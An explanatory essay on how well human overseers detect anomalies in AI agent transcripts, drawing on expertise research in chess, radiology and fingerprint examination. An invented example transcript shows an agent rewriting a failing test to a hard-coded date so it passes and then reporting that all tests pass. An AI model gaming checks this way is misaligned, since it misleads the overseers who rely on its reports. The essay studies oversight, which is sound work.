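# How Expertise Helps and Hinders People Who Check AI Reasoning for Anomalies

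## What overseers read, and how their success is measured

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when something goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls these two parts monitoring and intervention, and defines oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Under the European Union's AI Act, high-risk systems must have human oversight, and the people who do it should be able to spot anomalies. An overseer, meaning a person who checks what an AI system wrote or did and can object to it, does much of the monitoring by reading records of the system's work for signs that something is wrong.

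Research on skilled readers in other fields, such as radiologists, fingerprint examiners and chess players, gives some reason to doubt that experts will spot anomalies in AI reasoning better than novices do. Skill helps people recognise familiar patterns quickly, but it can also make them miss unfamiliar things.

### What there is to read, and who reads it

Overseers mainly read the transcript, the full record of an AI system's run: instructions, reasoning text, actions, tool results and answers. Reasoning text, also known as chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. Transcripts get long when the system is an agent, a model that plans and carries out a task by itself with software tools. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's overseer has to follow its reasoning text, the tools it picks and the arguments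 it passes to them, its plans, its exchanges with other modules, and its outputs. This material is dense, arrives quickly and is scattered across components that can change or disappear. Mitchell and her co-authors add that reasoning text may not reflect what drove the agent's actions, so an overseer can read every line and still misunderstand why the agent acted as it did.

An interpretability display is a picture or list meant to show what is happening inside a model. A typical display lists the features that are active at a given word. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers have linked to some concept.

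Many of the people who read transcripts are developers checking agents they use themselves. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 such developers in July and August 2025. They rarely looked at reasoning text while an agent was working. When they checked afterwards, they took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed much of the rest, though one participant insisted on reading and approving every line. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the interviewers, and the participants mostly gave their agents small tasks, where skimming does less harm than it would on a long run.

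Inside AI companies, automated monitors do nearly all the reading and pass a small share to staff. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the public figures. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. After automated filtering and AI-written summaries, people review about 50 of those. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding runs were sent for review. IT Brief UK reported that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts over five months, many of them because of deliberate testing by OpenAI staff, and that members of the company's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed them.

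Fewer readers work outside the companies. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, published an investigation of how agents behaved and reasoned in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, planted failures in real agent transcripts to see which ones Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors would miss.

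### Three kinds of anomaly

An anomaly is something in a transcript or display that a sound run would not contain, or the absence of something that a sound run would contain. There are three kinds, and readers find them in very different ways. An expected fault is one the reader had in mind before opening the transcript. For example, people who review AI-written code know that agents sometimes rig tests, so they look for rigged tests. An unexpected oddity is just as visible but fits no category the reader is looking for. The third kind is a missing step, which leaves nothing on the page for the reader to see.

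The following invented transcript contains one of each. A company asks an agent to make its nightly sales report run faster without changing the figures in it.

1. The agent reads the request and lists the files in the project.
2. It opens the report script and the tests that go with it.
3. It runs the script with a timer. The run takes 42 minutes.
4. Its reasoning text notes that the script queries the database separately for each of 1,200 shops.
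5. It replaces those queries with a single one that fetches all the shops together.
6. It runs the script again. The run takes six minutes.
7. It runs the tests. One fails, a test of the date in the report's heading.
8. It rewrites that test to check a date typed in by hand instead of the heading the script produces.
9. Its reasoning text says that it will keep the file names short, "as the second reviewer asked".
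10. It renames two files and updates the references to them.
11. It runs the tests again, and all of them pass.
12. It reports that the job now takes six minutes and that all tests pass.

Step 8 contains the expected fault. The hard-coded date means the test will pass whatever the script does, and an experienced code reviewer would probably be suspicious of any test edited right after it failed. Step 9 is odd because the transcript has no second reviewer and nobody in it asked for short file names. This might be a stray phrase with no consequences, or text from somewhere else might have reached the agent. An overseer would have to notice the oddity and then investigate to find out which. The transcript also contains no comparison of the new report's totals with the old ones, although the request was to leave the figures alone, so the sales figures may be wrong even though everything in the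 closing summary is true.

Gaube and colleagues' account of monitoring helps explain why these three should be hard in different ways. In their account, an overseer can catch a problem only if the relevant cue is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. The hard-coded date and the second reviewer are both available, but only the date matches something a code reviewer is already searching for. The missing comparison leaves no cue on the page, so the reader has to have an idea of what a sound run would include and notice what the transcript lacks.

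How this scheme classifies an anomaly depends partly on who is reading and what they know. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds, three annotators labelled 200 agent runs. One fault on their list was failing to read files that the task required. This would ordinarily be a missing step, but the annotators had a list of the required files for each run and could check each one, so the omission was close to an expected fault. An experiment on overseers is therefore hard to interpret unless it reports what the readers knew to look for.

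### Three kinds of expertise

"Expert" also needs defining, because a person can have a lot of one kind of expertise and little of another. Domain knowledge is skill in the subject the AI is working on, such as programming or medicine. Tool experience is practice in using AI systems. Transcript-reading experience is practice in examining records of AI behaviour for faults.

Of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, 13 had programmed for at least seven years and 12 used agents every day. But they said they seldom read the reasoning text closely, so their experience may not have given them much practice at reading transcripts. Reviewers can also know less about a domain than they appear to. One participant had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

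Gaube and colleagues draw a related distinction between experts in the task itself and people trained specifically to monitor AI systems. In their example of an AI tool that reads brain scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses while clinical safety officers watch for gradual changes in the tool's performance. There is no reason to assume that one person would be good at both jobs. Studies often recruit people who have several kinds of experience. The annotators for *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, for example, all had a background in AI research and were familiar with coding agents, execution records and software. If such people read transcripts well, it is hard to tell which part of their background helped.

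### Hits, false alarms, and two measures built from them

Suppose an overseer reads a set of transcripts, some faulty and some sound, and labels each one "faulty" or "sound". The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty transcripts that the overseer labels faulty. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound transcripts that the overseer labels faulty. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that H alone is a poor measure of skill because it depends both on how well the overseer can tell the two groups apart and on how readily the overseer says "faulty". For example, an overseer who labels every transcript faulty has a perfect hit rate without distinguishing between the two groups at all.

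Signal detection theory distinguishes between a reader's ability to tell faulty transcripts from sound ones and their readiness to call a transcript faulty. It assumes that each transcript gives the reader some evidence that something is wrong, and that the reader calls the transcript faulty when the evidence passes a threshold. Sound transcripts produce some evidence too, because harmless things can look suspicious. In the simplest version, the evidence from sound transcripts follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evidence from faulty ones follows the same curve shifted right by a distance d′, which is the reader's sensitivity.

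Call the threshold k, and let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) = 0. F is the part of the "sound" curve above k, which gives k = −z(F). H is the part of the "faulty" curve above k, which gives z(H) = d′ − k. Putting these together gives the first formula. The second measures how far the threshold sits from the midpoint between the two curves, k − d′/2:

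d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The criterion, c, measures how much evidence a reader requires before calling a case faulty. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies both formulas to language models deciding when to act, describes a positive c as conservative. For an overseer, a positive c means a reluctance to flag cases, a negative c means a readiness to flag them, and a c of zero means no leaning either way.

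Three hypothetical readers each check 100 faulty and 100 sound transcripts. Reader A's rates come from a worked example in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, a paper on how people judge sentences. The other two readers' rates are made up for comparison.

| Reader | Faulty transcripts flagged | Sound transcripts flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
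| B | 80 | 10 | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| C | 50 | 2 | 2.05 | +1.03 |

A and B catch the same share of faults. For A, z(0.80) = 0.842 and z(0.40) = −0.253, so d′ is 0.842 + 0.253, or about 1.10. For B, z(0.10) = −1.282, so d′ is about 2.12. B is much better at telling faulty transcripts from sound ones, but the two would score the same in a study that counted only the faults they caught. C misses half the faults and would look like the worst of the three on hit rate. But C is nearly as sensitive as B, and misses more faults because C needs far more evidence before objecting.

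Telling C to flag more readily would probably help, but telling A to do so would mostly produce more false alarms. Radiology had a similar problem in the 1940s, when researchers found that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that part of the disagreement was traced to differences in criterion. Radiologists were then told to go through all images with a low threshold, and afterwards to re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold.

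The formulas fully separate skill from readiness to flag only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Researchers can't test that assumption with yes-or-no verdicts; they need readers to rate their confidence. The assumption may well fail for transcripts, since faulty runs can go wrong in many ways and may vary more than sound ones. Also, d′ has no finite value when a reader flags none of the sound transcripts or all of the faulty ones, which is a problem in small studies.

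Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed these two measures for studying how well people detect AI errors. The measures are especially useful for transcripts because a long, careful-looking record could affect a reader in two opposite ways, both described in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). It might make errors harder to catch, which would lower d′. Or each additional step might give the reader something more to doubt, which would push c towards rejection and raise false alarms on correct work. The overseers in that experiment were language models, so it doesn't show which effect occurs in people.

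Measured success also depends on who decides which transcripts are faulty. For *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a human annotator read 30 transcripts without knowing the automated judges' verdicts, and could mark a case as a "tough call" or answer "can't tell". The annotator and the judge disagreed about certain file edits. The annotator had treated the edits as immaterial, but the written definition counted any file edit made while answering a question, and the paper attributes the disagreement to the human misreading the rules. A reader who uses a different definition of a fault will score as insensitive even if they saw everything.

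Neither H nor F is public for the people who read transcripts at AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of these reviewers comparable to the tests of the automated monitors that screen transcripts before them. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Evidence on how well skilled people do this therefore has to come from experiments and from older research on other kinds of experts.

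Those experiments also need a separate hit rate for each kind of anomaly. If overseers only give a verdict on the whole transcript, one who flags the sales-report transcript because of the hard-coded date scores a hit even after missing the second reviewer and never wondering about the totals. A rising d′ could then mean only that overseers recognize rigged tests more quickly. To score each kind separately, experimenters need readers to point to what they found or name what is absent, and they need to count the false alarms readers raise. The experiments can then test whether detection of expected faults, unexpected oddities and missing steps all improves as a reader gains domain knowledge, tool experience or transcript-reading experience, or whether detection of expected faults improves while detection of the other two gets worse.

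## Chunking: what experts recognise at a glance, and what recognition hides

Skilled people find familiar things fast partly because they perceive and remember a familiar group of elements as one unit, which psychologists call a chunk. A fluent reader does this with common words, and a programmer may do it with a common loop. Much of the evidence comes from chess, because chess ratings measure skill precisely and a researcher can shuffle the pieces on a board into a meaningless arrangement. Chess experiments also measure unusually exactly what experts lose by relying on what they recognise.

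### What a chess master remembers after five seconds

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters remember more of a position than weaker players do, though they do not consider more moves. After looking at a position for five seconds, a master could rebuild it almost perfectly, while players below master level did much worse. The masters lost this advantage when the pieces stood on random squares, so it can't have come simply from better memory.

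In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tried to identify the groups of pieces that masters remember as single items. Short-term memory holds only about five items, so a master who remembers 20 pieces must be packing four or five into each. They tested one master, one strong club player and one beginner. They took 20 positions from published games and made eight more by randomly rearranging the pieces of real positions. In the memory task, a player saw a board for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. In the copying task, the player could look back at the board as often as necessary while rebuilding it. Chase and Simon used video recordings to measure the time between placing one piece and the next.

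In positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. In endgames, which have about half as many pieces, the scores were eight, seven and four. On the random boards, skill made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

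The timings showed where one chunk ended and the next began. In the copying task, players who placed several pieces without looking back seldom paused for more than two seconds between them. Chase and Simon therefore treated a two-second pause as a boundary between chunks, and checked this against the chess relations between pieces placed consecutively. Pieces placed in quick succession tended to be related: they stood on adjacent squares, one defended the other, or they were pawns in a row. Pieces on either side of a long pause were related little more often than chance would predict. The relations between pieces placed after a single glance in the copying task closely matched those between pieces separated by short pauses in the memory task (a correlation of 0.89). Because the two tasks were quite different, this match is good evidence that the chunks were real.

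How players stored the chunks matters more for finding faults. Chase and Simon proposed that a player's short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which the player uses to retrieve the pieces from long-term memory. If so, some of what a master "remembers" about a board comes from earlier boards. If one pawn in a familiar formation stood a square out of place, a master who had stored only the label would recall it on its usual square. The experiment did not test this, but it follows from the proposal.

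The master was not just remembering particular games. In a further test with nine new positions, he recognised four, always within a second, but he recalled them only about as well (83%) as the others (79%). He also complained that some of the original positions looked "unreasonable" and that he could not make sense of a board in the middle of an exchange of pieces. His recall rose from 62% to 81% when the researchers switched to quieter positions. The rise could mean that recognition fades as material gets less typical, or only that the new positions were easier, since the other two players each improved by 15 percentage points.

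The study tested only three players, but its main result has held up. The one correction is that later work, reported by Reingold and Sheridan (2023), found a very small but reliable advantage for experts on random boards. They think this is probably because a random arrangement sometimes contains a familiar configuration by accident, which fits the chunking account well. Gobet and Waters list programming and medicine among the other fields in which experts remember briefly presented material far better than non-experts.

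### Templates with open slots

A chunk of four or five pieces is too small to explain everything strong players do, and Simon later worked with Fernand Gobet on a refinement called template theory. The theory, summarised in *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), is that with enough practice some chunks develop into templates, which have slots where the player can quickly store information that varies between positions. A template for a castled king, for example, might fix the king, the rook and the pawns in front of them, and leave a slot for the knight's position.

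Template theory suggests that experts should be flexible. According to Bilalić and colleagues, players with templates can notice finer details than weaker players and quickly change their description of a position, so they should be harder to trap in a stereotyped response. Research on how skills become automatic suggests the opposite. Practised responses are fast and hard to stop once triggered, so an expert may give the usual response in a case that needs an unusual one.

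The theory also suggests which details an expert would miss. The expert has to look at details that often vary in order to fill their slots, but can assume the details that are nearly always the same, because these belong to the fixed part. Faults in the fixed part should therefore be harder for experts to see than faults in a slot. This is an inference from the theory, and the chess recall experiments do not test it.

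### Recognising an abnormal X-ray from a glimpse

Radiologists show a faster kind of recognition, in which they judge a whole image before they have had time to search it. In 1975, Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, too short a time for a deliberate search. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* (2022) reports that the experienced radiologists in that study noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1. By the formulas for d′ and criterion, a reader with a d′ of 1 and no bias towards either answer would flag 69% of abnormal images and 31% of normal ones, which is far better than guessing but far too inaccurate for a diagnosis.

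Karla Evans and colleagues ran similar experiments with mammograms in 2013. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, report that the radiologists reached a d′ of about 0.7 after 250 milliseconds and about 1 after two seconds, while novices could not tell normal from abnormal. After half a second, the radiologists were no better than chance at marking where the abnormality was. In 2016, Evans and colleagues again found a d′ of about 1 after half a second and chance performance at locating the abnormality. BWH Bulletin's *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in ‘Blink of an Eye’* (2016) reports that the radiologists identified abnormal mammograms about 75% of the time. If that figure is a hit rate, a d′ of 1 implies that they also flagged about 37% of the normal ones.

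Radiologists can tell that an image is abnormal without knowing where the abnormality is, perhaps because they respond to the texture of the whole breast. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 radiologists older mammograms of women whose cancer was found only at a later screening. Some of these mammograms had no visible sign of cancer. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* cites this kind of work as evidence for a signal that does not depend on any lesion, since radiologists do better than chance on images without visible signs and on images of the healthy breast opposite a cancer.

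Other experiments suggest that a glimpse can also show radiologists where an abnormality is. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich found that 250 milliseconds was enough for radiologists to detect and locate a mass. In a later experiment, reported in *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, Carrigan, Curby and colleagues (2019) flashed chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds during a task in which the lung nodules were irrelevant. The nodules still drew radiologists' attention to their location, but did not do so for people without radiological training. These results may not conflict with those of Evans and colleagues. A distinct mass gives the eye a specific place to look, whereas their mammograms also included subtle distortions of the tissue, which radiologists find hard to locate even with unlimited time.

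People need training to have this ability, and more time does not make up for a lack of it. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (2021), untrained viewers performed at chance both after half a second and with no time limit. Longer viewing did not make the radiologists dramatically more accurate either, which suggests that they got most of the benefit of recognition almost at once.

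People who search carefully still find a lot that they miss at a glance. In *Lung lesions*, Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988) showed four observers chest X-rays of 40 patients with obvious cancers, 40 with subtle ones and 40 healthy people. After a quarter of a second, the observers detected 70% of the obvious cancers and 30% of the subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98% and 74%. So an observer who relied on the first impression would miss subtle cancers much more often than obvious ones.

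First impressions are also inconsistent. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (2023), 39 radiologists rated the same mammograms on two occasions, seeing each image for half a second. Only 13 were consistent enough between the two occasions to meet the minimum standard for reliability, a coefficient of 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between different radiologists was 0.31.

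An overseer can't read a transcript in a quarter of a second, so the exposure times don't apply directly. The nearest equivalent would be a first impression from a run's overall features, such as its length or a long string of failed commands. The radiology results suggest that this impression could be informative for someone who had seen thousands of runs, but that it might not tell them which line to look at and would be a bad reason to stop reading.

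### Fingerprint examiners searching intact and scrambled prints

Recalling a chessboard is a different task from finding something on it. *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search* (Robson, Tangen and Searston, 2021) tested search directly, with 44 accredited fingerprint examiners and 44 novices of the same age, gender and education. The examiners had an average of 15 years' experience in the field.

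In one task, participants saw a small fragment of a fingerprint and had to click on the place where it appeared in a larger print. Half the fragments came from areas that people had marked as useful for identifying a print, such as its centre or a point where ridges split. The other half came from areas marked as least useful, such as smudges and plain stretches of ridges. The researchers scrambled half of the larger prints but kept the fragment in the same place. They combined speed and accuracy into one score, with zero as the average.

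The examiners did better than the novices in intact prints (0.42 against −0.22) and about the same in scrambled ones (−0.06 against −0.15). They were also much better at finding useful fragments (1.04 against 0.16), but no better at finding the less useful ones. Among the examiners, experience ranged from five to 40 years but made no measurable difference.

Robson and colleagues predicted that examiners would outperform novices only on useful fragments in intact prints. But the examiners were also better at finding useful fragments in scrambled prints, perhaps because they could hold more of a meaningful fragment in mind while they searched. The novices did better in only one condition, less useful fragments in scrambled prints (−0.29 against the examiners' −0.82). That difference was modest and came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

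A second task produced a different pattern. The same people looked at two prints side by side and had to find the one place where the prints differed. In intact prints, the examiners were better at finding changes in useful areas (1.28 against 0.49) and in less useful areas (1.02 against 0.11). In scrambled prints they had no advantage in either. Robson and colleagues suggest that the pattern differed because nothing in this task told participants where the change might be, so concentrating on the areas that usually matter would have been a poor strategy.

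The comparison task is the more encouraging of the two for overseers. The examiners could see details that looked unimportant when they had a reason to check everything and a second print to check it against. Most transcripts have no correct copy to compare them with, so an overseer is more often like an examiner searching a single print with an idea of what is worth finding.

### When a familiar answer hides a better one

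In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with jugs. The first five could all be solved by the same method. The next two could also be solved by a much shorter one, which over 80% of the participants missed. When the next puzzle could be solved only by the short method, 64% failed it, compared with 5% of people who had not practised the long method. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. A familiar idea comes to mind first and stops people from finding a better one.

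Luchins's participants had only a few minutes of practice, so they were not experts. Bilalić and colleagues looked for the effect in 34 strong chess players, using a position in which White could force checkmate in two ways. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that all young players learn, in which White gives up the queen to make an enemy piece block its own king's escape. The other took only three moves but was less familiar. The researchers gave the players unlimited time and told them to find the shortest win.

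Players who missed the three-move mate then saw a second version of the position. It differed only in the placement of one black bishop, which now prevented the smothered mate but not the three-move mate. Weaker players saw only this second version, which showed how hard the shorter solution was to find when no familiar one was available.

| Players | Skill, in standard deviations above average | Found the short mate when the familiar one was available | Found it when the familiar one was blocked |
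|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| International Masters | 5 | 3 of 6 | all |
| Masters | 4 | 2 of 11 | all |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0 of 11 | all |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 5 of 8 |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 1 of 8 |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0 of 8 |

Bilalić and colleagues measured the effect by comparing stronger players with weaker ones. With the familiar answer available, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and Masters did about as well as Class B players. In both cases the familiar answer lowered the stronger players' performance by the equivalent of three standard deviations of skill, or 600 rating points. A player rated that far above an opponent almost never loses. The groups were small, and the figure for Candidate Masters is less informative because both they and the Class C players scored zero.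 But performance fell by a similar amount in other positions, where the familiar move won an advantage and a less familiar one won more.

Every player in the experiment noticed the familiar smothered mate first, but the grandmasters all found the shorter mate within a few more seconds. Bilalić and colleagues think that grandmasters know the less common pattern well enough to recognise it quickly too.

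The experts did worse than they could without the distraction, but the experiment does not show novices beating experts. The researchers also tried the original position on some players weaker than Candidate Masters, and all of them missed the short mate. The experts' loss is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on them, partly because experts don't expect it. Twelve strong players who saw both solutions guessed that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one, but only 18% of Masters and no Candidate Masters did.

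#### What the players were looking at

An eye-tracking experiment helps explain the failures. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet first published the results in *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008) and describe them again in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010). One group of Candidate Masters saw the original position, and another saw the version with the smothered mate blocked. The researchers recorded how long each player looked at squares that mattered only for the smothered mate and at squares that mattered only for the shorter mate.

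Nobody in the group with the original position found the shorter mate. They said they had spotted the smothered mate and were looking for something quicker. They were sincere, but they kept looking back at the smothered-mate squares and spent little time on the others. The players in the other group all found the shorter mate. They looked about equally at both sets of squares at first, then shifted to the squares for the shorter mate shortly before they announced it.

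Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 novices on new positions. In one position, a familiar-looking attack was a good move, but there was a better move elsewhere on the board. Eight experts and eight novices chose the familiar move, and they kept looking at that part of the board throughout. The nine experts who found the best move gradually looked away from the familiar one. In three other positions, the familiar move was a blunder. All of the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and both groups moved their attention elsewhere.

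So a familiar idea does most harm when it is good enough, because the player then has less reason to keep looking than if it had plainly failed. Only one of these positions had a familiar move that was good but not best, so the even split between experts and novices is weak evidence that skill offers no protection. Sheridan and Reingold also warn that the total time a player spends looking at a region can exaggerate how stuck the player is, because the player may look back at it to plan how a new move would affect it.

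### Three ways to miss a fault, and how to tell them apart

These experiments show more than one kind of failure, and any of them could cause an overseer to miss a fault in a familiar-looking passage.

When a reader recognises a familiar type of passage, their stored version of that type can replace the details of the passage in front of them. Busey and Dror, in *Special Abilities and Vulnerabilities in Forensic Expertise*, describe how parts that often occur together become fused into a single perceptual unit, and argue that experts' existing knowledge increasingly shapes how they process information. Bilalić and colleagues give the example of a 1949 experiment in which many people who were shown a black three of hearts reported a red one, even after looking at it for a full second.

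A first explanation can also direct what the reader looks at afterwards, as the smothered mate did. The reader may then never properly examine the faulty detail. They may correctly understand what they did examine, and feel that they have considered the alternatives.

The third possibility is that the reader simply skims or stops too soon, and would have missed an equally small fault in an unfamiliar passage. Bilalić and colleagues argue that haste does not explain who missed the shorter mate. Players who found it needed a median of seven to ten seconds after spotting the smothered mate, and players who missed it searched for eight or nine seconds before giving up. This comparison between players is convincing, but it does not rule out haste altogether, because experts who saw only the version with the smothered mate blocked took 37 seconds on average to find the answer. Having already found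 one solution may have made the players who missed the shorter mate stop early as well as look in the wrong place.

An experiment could distinguish the three by tracking readers' eye movements, asking readers afterwards to reproduce the faulty detail, and varying how much time they have and whether the familiar explanation is present. The predictions would be as follows.

| Cause of the miss | Eyes on the faulty detail | Memory of the detail | Effect of more reading time | Effect of removing the familiar explanation |
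|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk replaces its details | yes | the usual version, given with confidence | small | small, if the passage itself still looks familiar |
| First explanation directs looking | seldom | vague or none | small | reader finds the fault |
| Haste | seldom, and little time on other details too | vague or none | reader finds the fault | small |

The clearest sign that a chunk has replaced its details is that a reader looks straight at the fault and later describes the correct version. If removing the familiar explanation lets the reader find the fault without extra time, the explanation was directing the search. The reader was hurrying if extra time is enough to find the fault with the explanation still in place. Both causes can act together, so the experiment has to vary time and explanation separately.

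Each of these differs somewhat from inattentional blindness, in which people miss a visible but unexpected thing because their attention is on another task. The chess players were explicitly looking for a shorter solution, which the better move provided.

### What a programmer might group together in the sales-report transcript

We can only infer which lines of a transcript a programmer takes in as one unit, because the chess and fingerprint experiments do not show this. Steps 3 to 6 of the invented transcript about the slow sales report are a likely example. In those steps, the agent replaces 1,200 separate queries, one for each shop, with a single query. Programmers call the slow pattern the "N+1 query" problem, and it has a standard fix. An experienced reader could well compress all four steps into "it had an N+1 problem and fixed it", while a beginner would have to work out what each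 step was for.

Step 5 could contain a fault. The old script queried each shop in turn, so a shop with no sales would still appear in the report with a zero. The new query has to combine a list of shops with a table of sales, and the most common way of doing this returns only shops with at least one sale, so the others would disappear from the report. The company's total would stay the same, but its average per shop would be too high, and nobody would see that a shop had stopped selling. A worse version would count some sales twice. In either case, the faulty query might differ from a correct one by only a word or a line, and the script would still run in six minutes.

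If a chunk had replaced the query's details, the reader would have looked at the query but remembered the ordinary, correct fix. An experimenter could test this by asking the reader to write down how the new query combines the two tables. If the reader confidently describes a query that keeps every shop, when the one they just read doesn't, they have supplied that detail from memory.

The familiar explanation could mislead a reader later in the transcript. "The script was slow because of 1,200 queries" is true, and the drop from 42 minutes to six confirms it. As with the smothered mate, the familiar answer works, so nothing prompts the reader to look further. A reader who has accepted it will tend to look for evidence about speed, which the transcript supplies, and may not check whether the report still contains the same figures. To test this, an experimenter could give other readers the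 same new query without the timings or the reasoning about why the script was slow. If they checked which shops the query returned and readers of the full transcript did not, the explanation would be the cause of the oversight.

Haste may also be the cause, since the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed skimmed a lot. If so, readers who had to spend ten minutes on the transcript would find the missing shops without other help.

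A programmer who has lost rows this way before might react differently at step 5. That programmer knows that the way a query combines its tables varies and needs checking, much as the grandmasters knew a second pattern that the Candidate Masters did not think of in time. So if two programmers with equally long careers read the same line, only one of them might see anything to check.

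## Unexpected findings in plain view: does expertise protect against missing them?

Checking the query is part of a programmer's job, so a programmer reading the sales-report transcript has reason to look for errors like the lost shops at step 5, even if they overlook that one. They have no reason to look for a stray mention of a "second reviewer" at step 9, and could read past it without noticing anything wrong, even though the words are in plain view. Psychologists have studied whether skill makes such misses more or less likely, mostly by adding an unexpected gorilla to the material people are examining.

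### What counts as inattentional blindness

In the best-known demonstration of inattentional blindness, people watch a video of two teams passing basketballs and count the passes between players in white shirts. While counting, about half miss a person in a gorilla suit who walks through the game.

Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, set three conditions for an experiment on inattentional blindness, which exclude many failures to notice something obvious. The object must be entirely unexpected. People must be able to do their main task without detecting it. The experimenter must also establish directly whether they noticed it, by asking them or by recording an action that leaves no doubt. People who know that something odd may turn up will reserve some attention for it, and the experiment then measures how well they divide their attention. Each participant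 can therefore supply only one usable answer.

What people notice depends on their attentional set, meaning the features and categories they are looking for. Hults and colleagues describe experiments in which people tracked black shapes on a screen and ignored white ones. These people noticed an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one, and the pattern reversed when they tracked the white shapes instead. A job, a checklist or a habit can create an attentional set, just as an experimenter's instructions can.

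People see the object easily once they look for it, so poor eyesight does not explain the misses. Many of those who miss it even look directly at it the first time. Memmert (2006), in *The effects of eye movements, age, and expertise on inattentional blindness*, tracked children's eyes during the gorilla video. Those who missed the gorilla had looked at it for about a second on average, as long as those who noticed it. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, call such misses "looked but failed to see" errors and include overlooked typos in the same category.

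Forgetting is harder to rule out. People usually answer questions about the object after it has gone, so someone could see it and forget it a moment later. That person would have been aware of the object for a while, whereas a person with inattentional blindness never was. *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness* (Rensink, 2025) still lists this as an unsettled question.

People may also see a little and not report it. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) reports five online experiments with 25,000 people. In the first, people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer, and an unexpected red line appeared to one side. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When asked which side the line had been on, 63.6% of these people answered correctly, although guessing would give 50%. In another experiment, some people were shown no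 line, so the researchers could measure bias in the answers to "did you notice anything unusual?" The criterion was 0.31, which means people leaned towards "no". The usual question therefore somewhat exaggerates how much people miss. But the display lasted a fifth of a second, and the results are group averages, which do not show how much any one person saw.

### Radiologists who missed a gorilla and a tumour

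In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. A CT scan is a stack of X-ray slices that the reader scrolls through. Each scan contained about ten nodules, and the radiologists had about three minutes per scan. In the last scan, a picture of a gorilla faded in and out over five slices. The gorilla measured 29 by 50 millimetres, 48 times the size of an average nodule.

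Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices that contained it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of them looked straight at it. The gorilla was close to a nodule, which may have distracted them.

Drew and colleagues also tested 25 people with no medical training, and none of them saw the gorilla, so the study does not show that expertise caused the radiologists' misses. The novices found 12% of the nodules, and the radiologists found 55%. The published p-value for the difference in noticing the gorilla is .0497, just under the customary limit of .05, but Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives .0502. If one novice had noticed the gorilla, that test would have given about .19. Hults and colleagues conclude that too few people in either group saw the gorilla for the study to give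 clear evidence about expertise.

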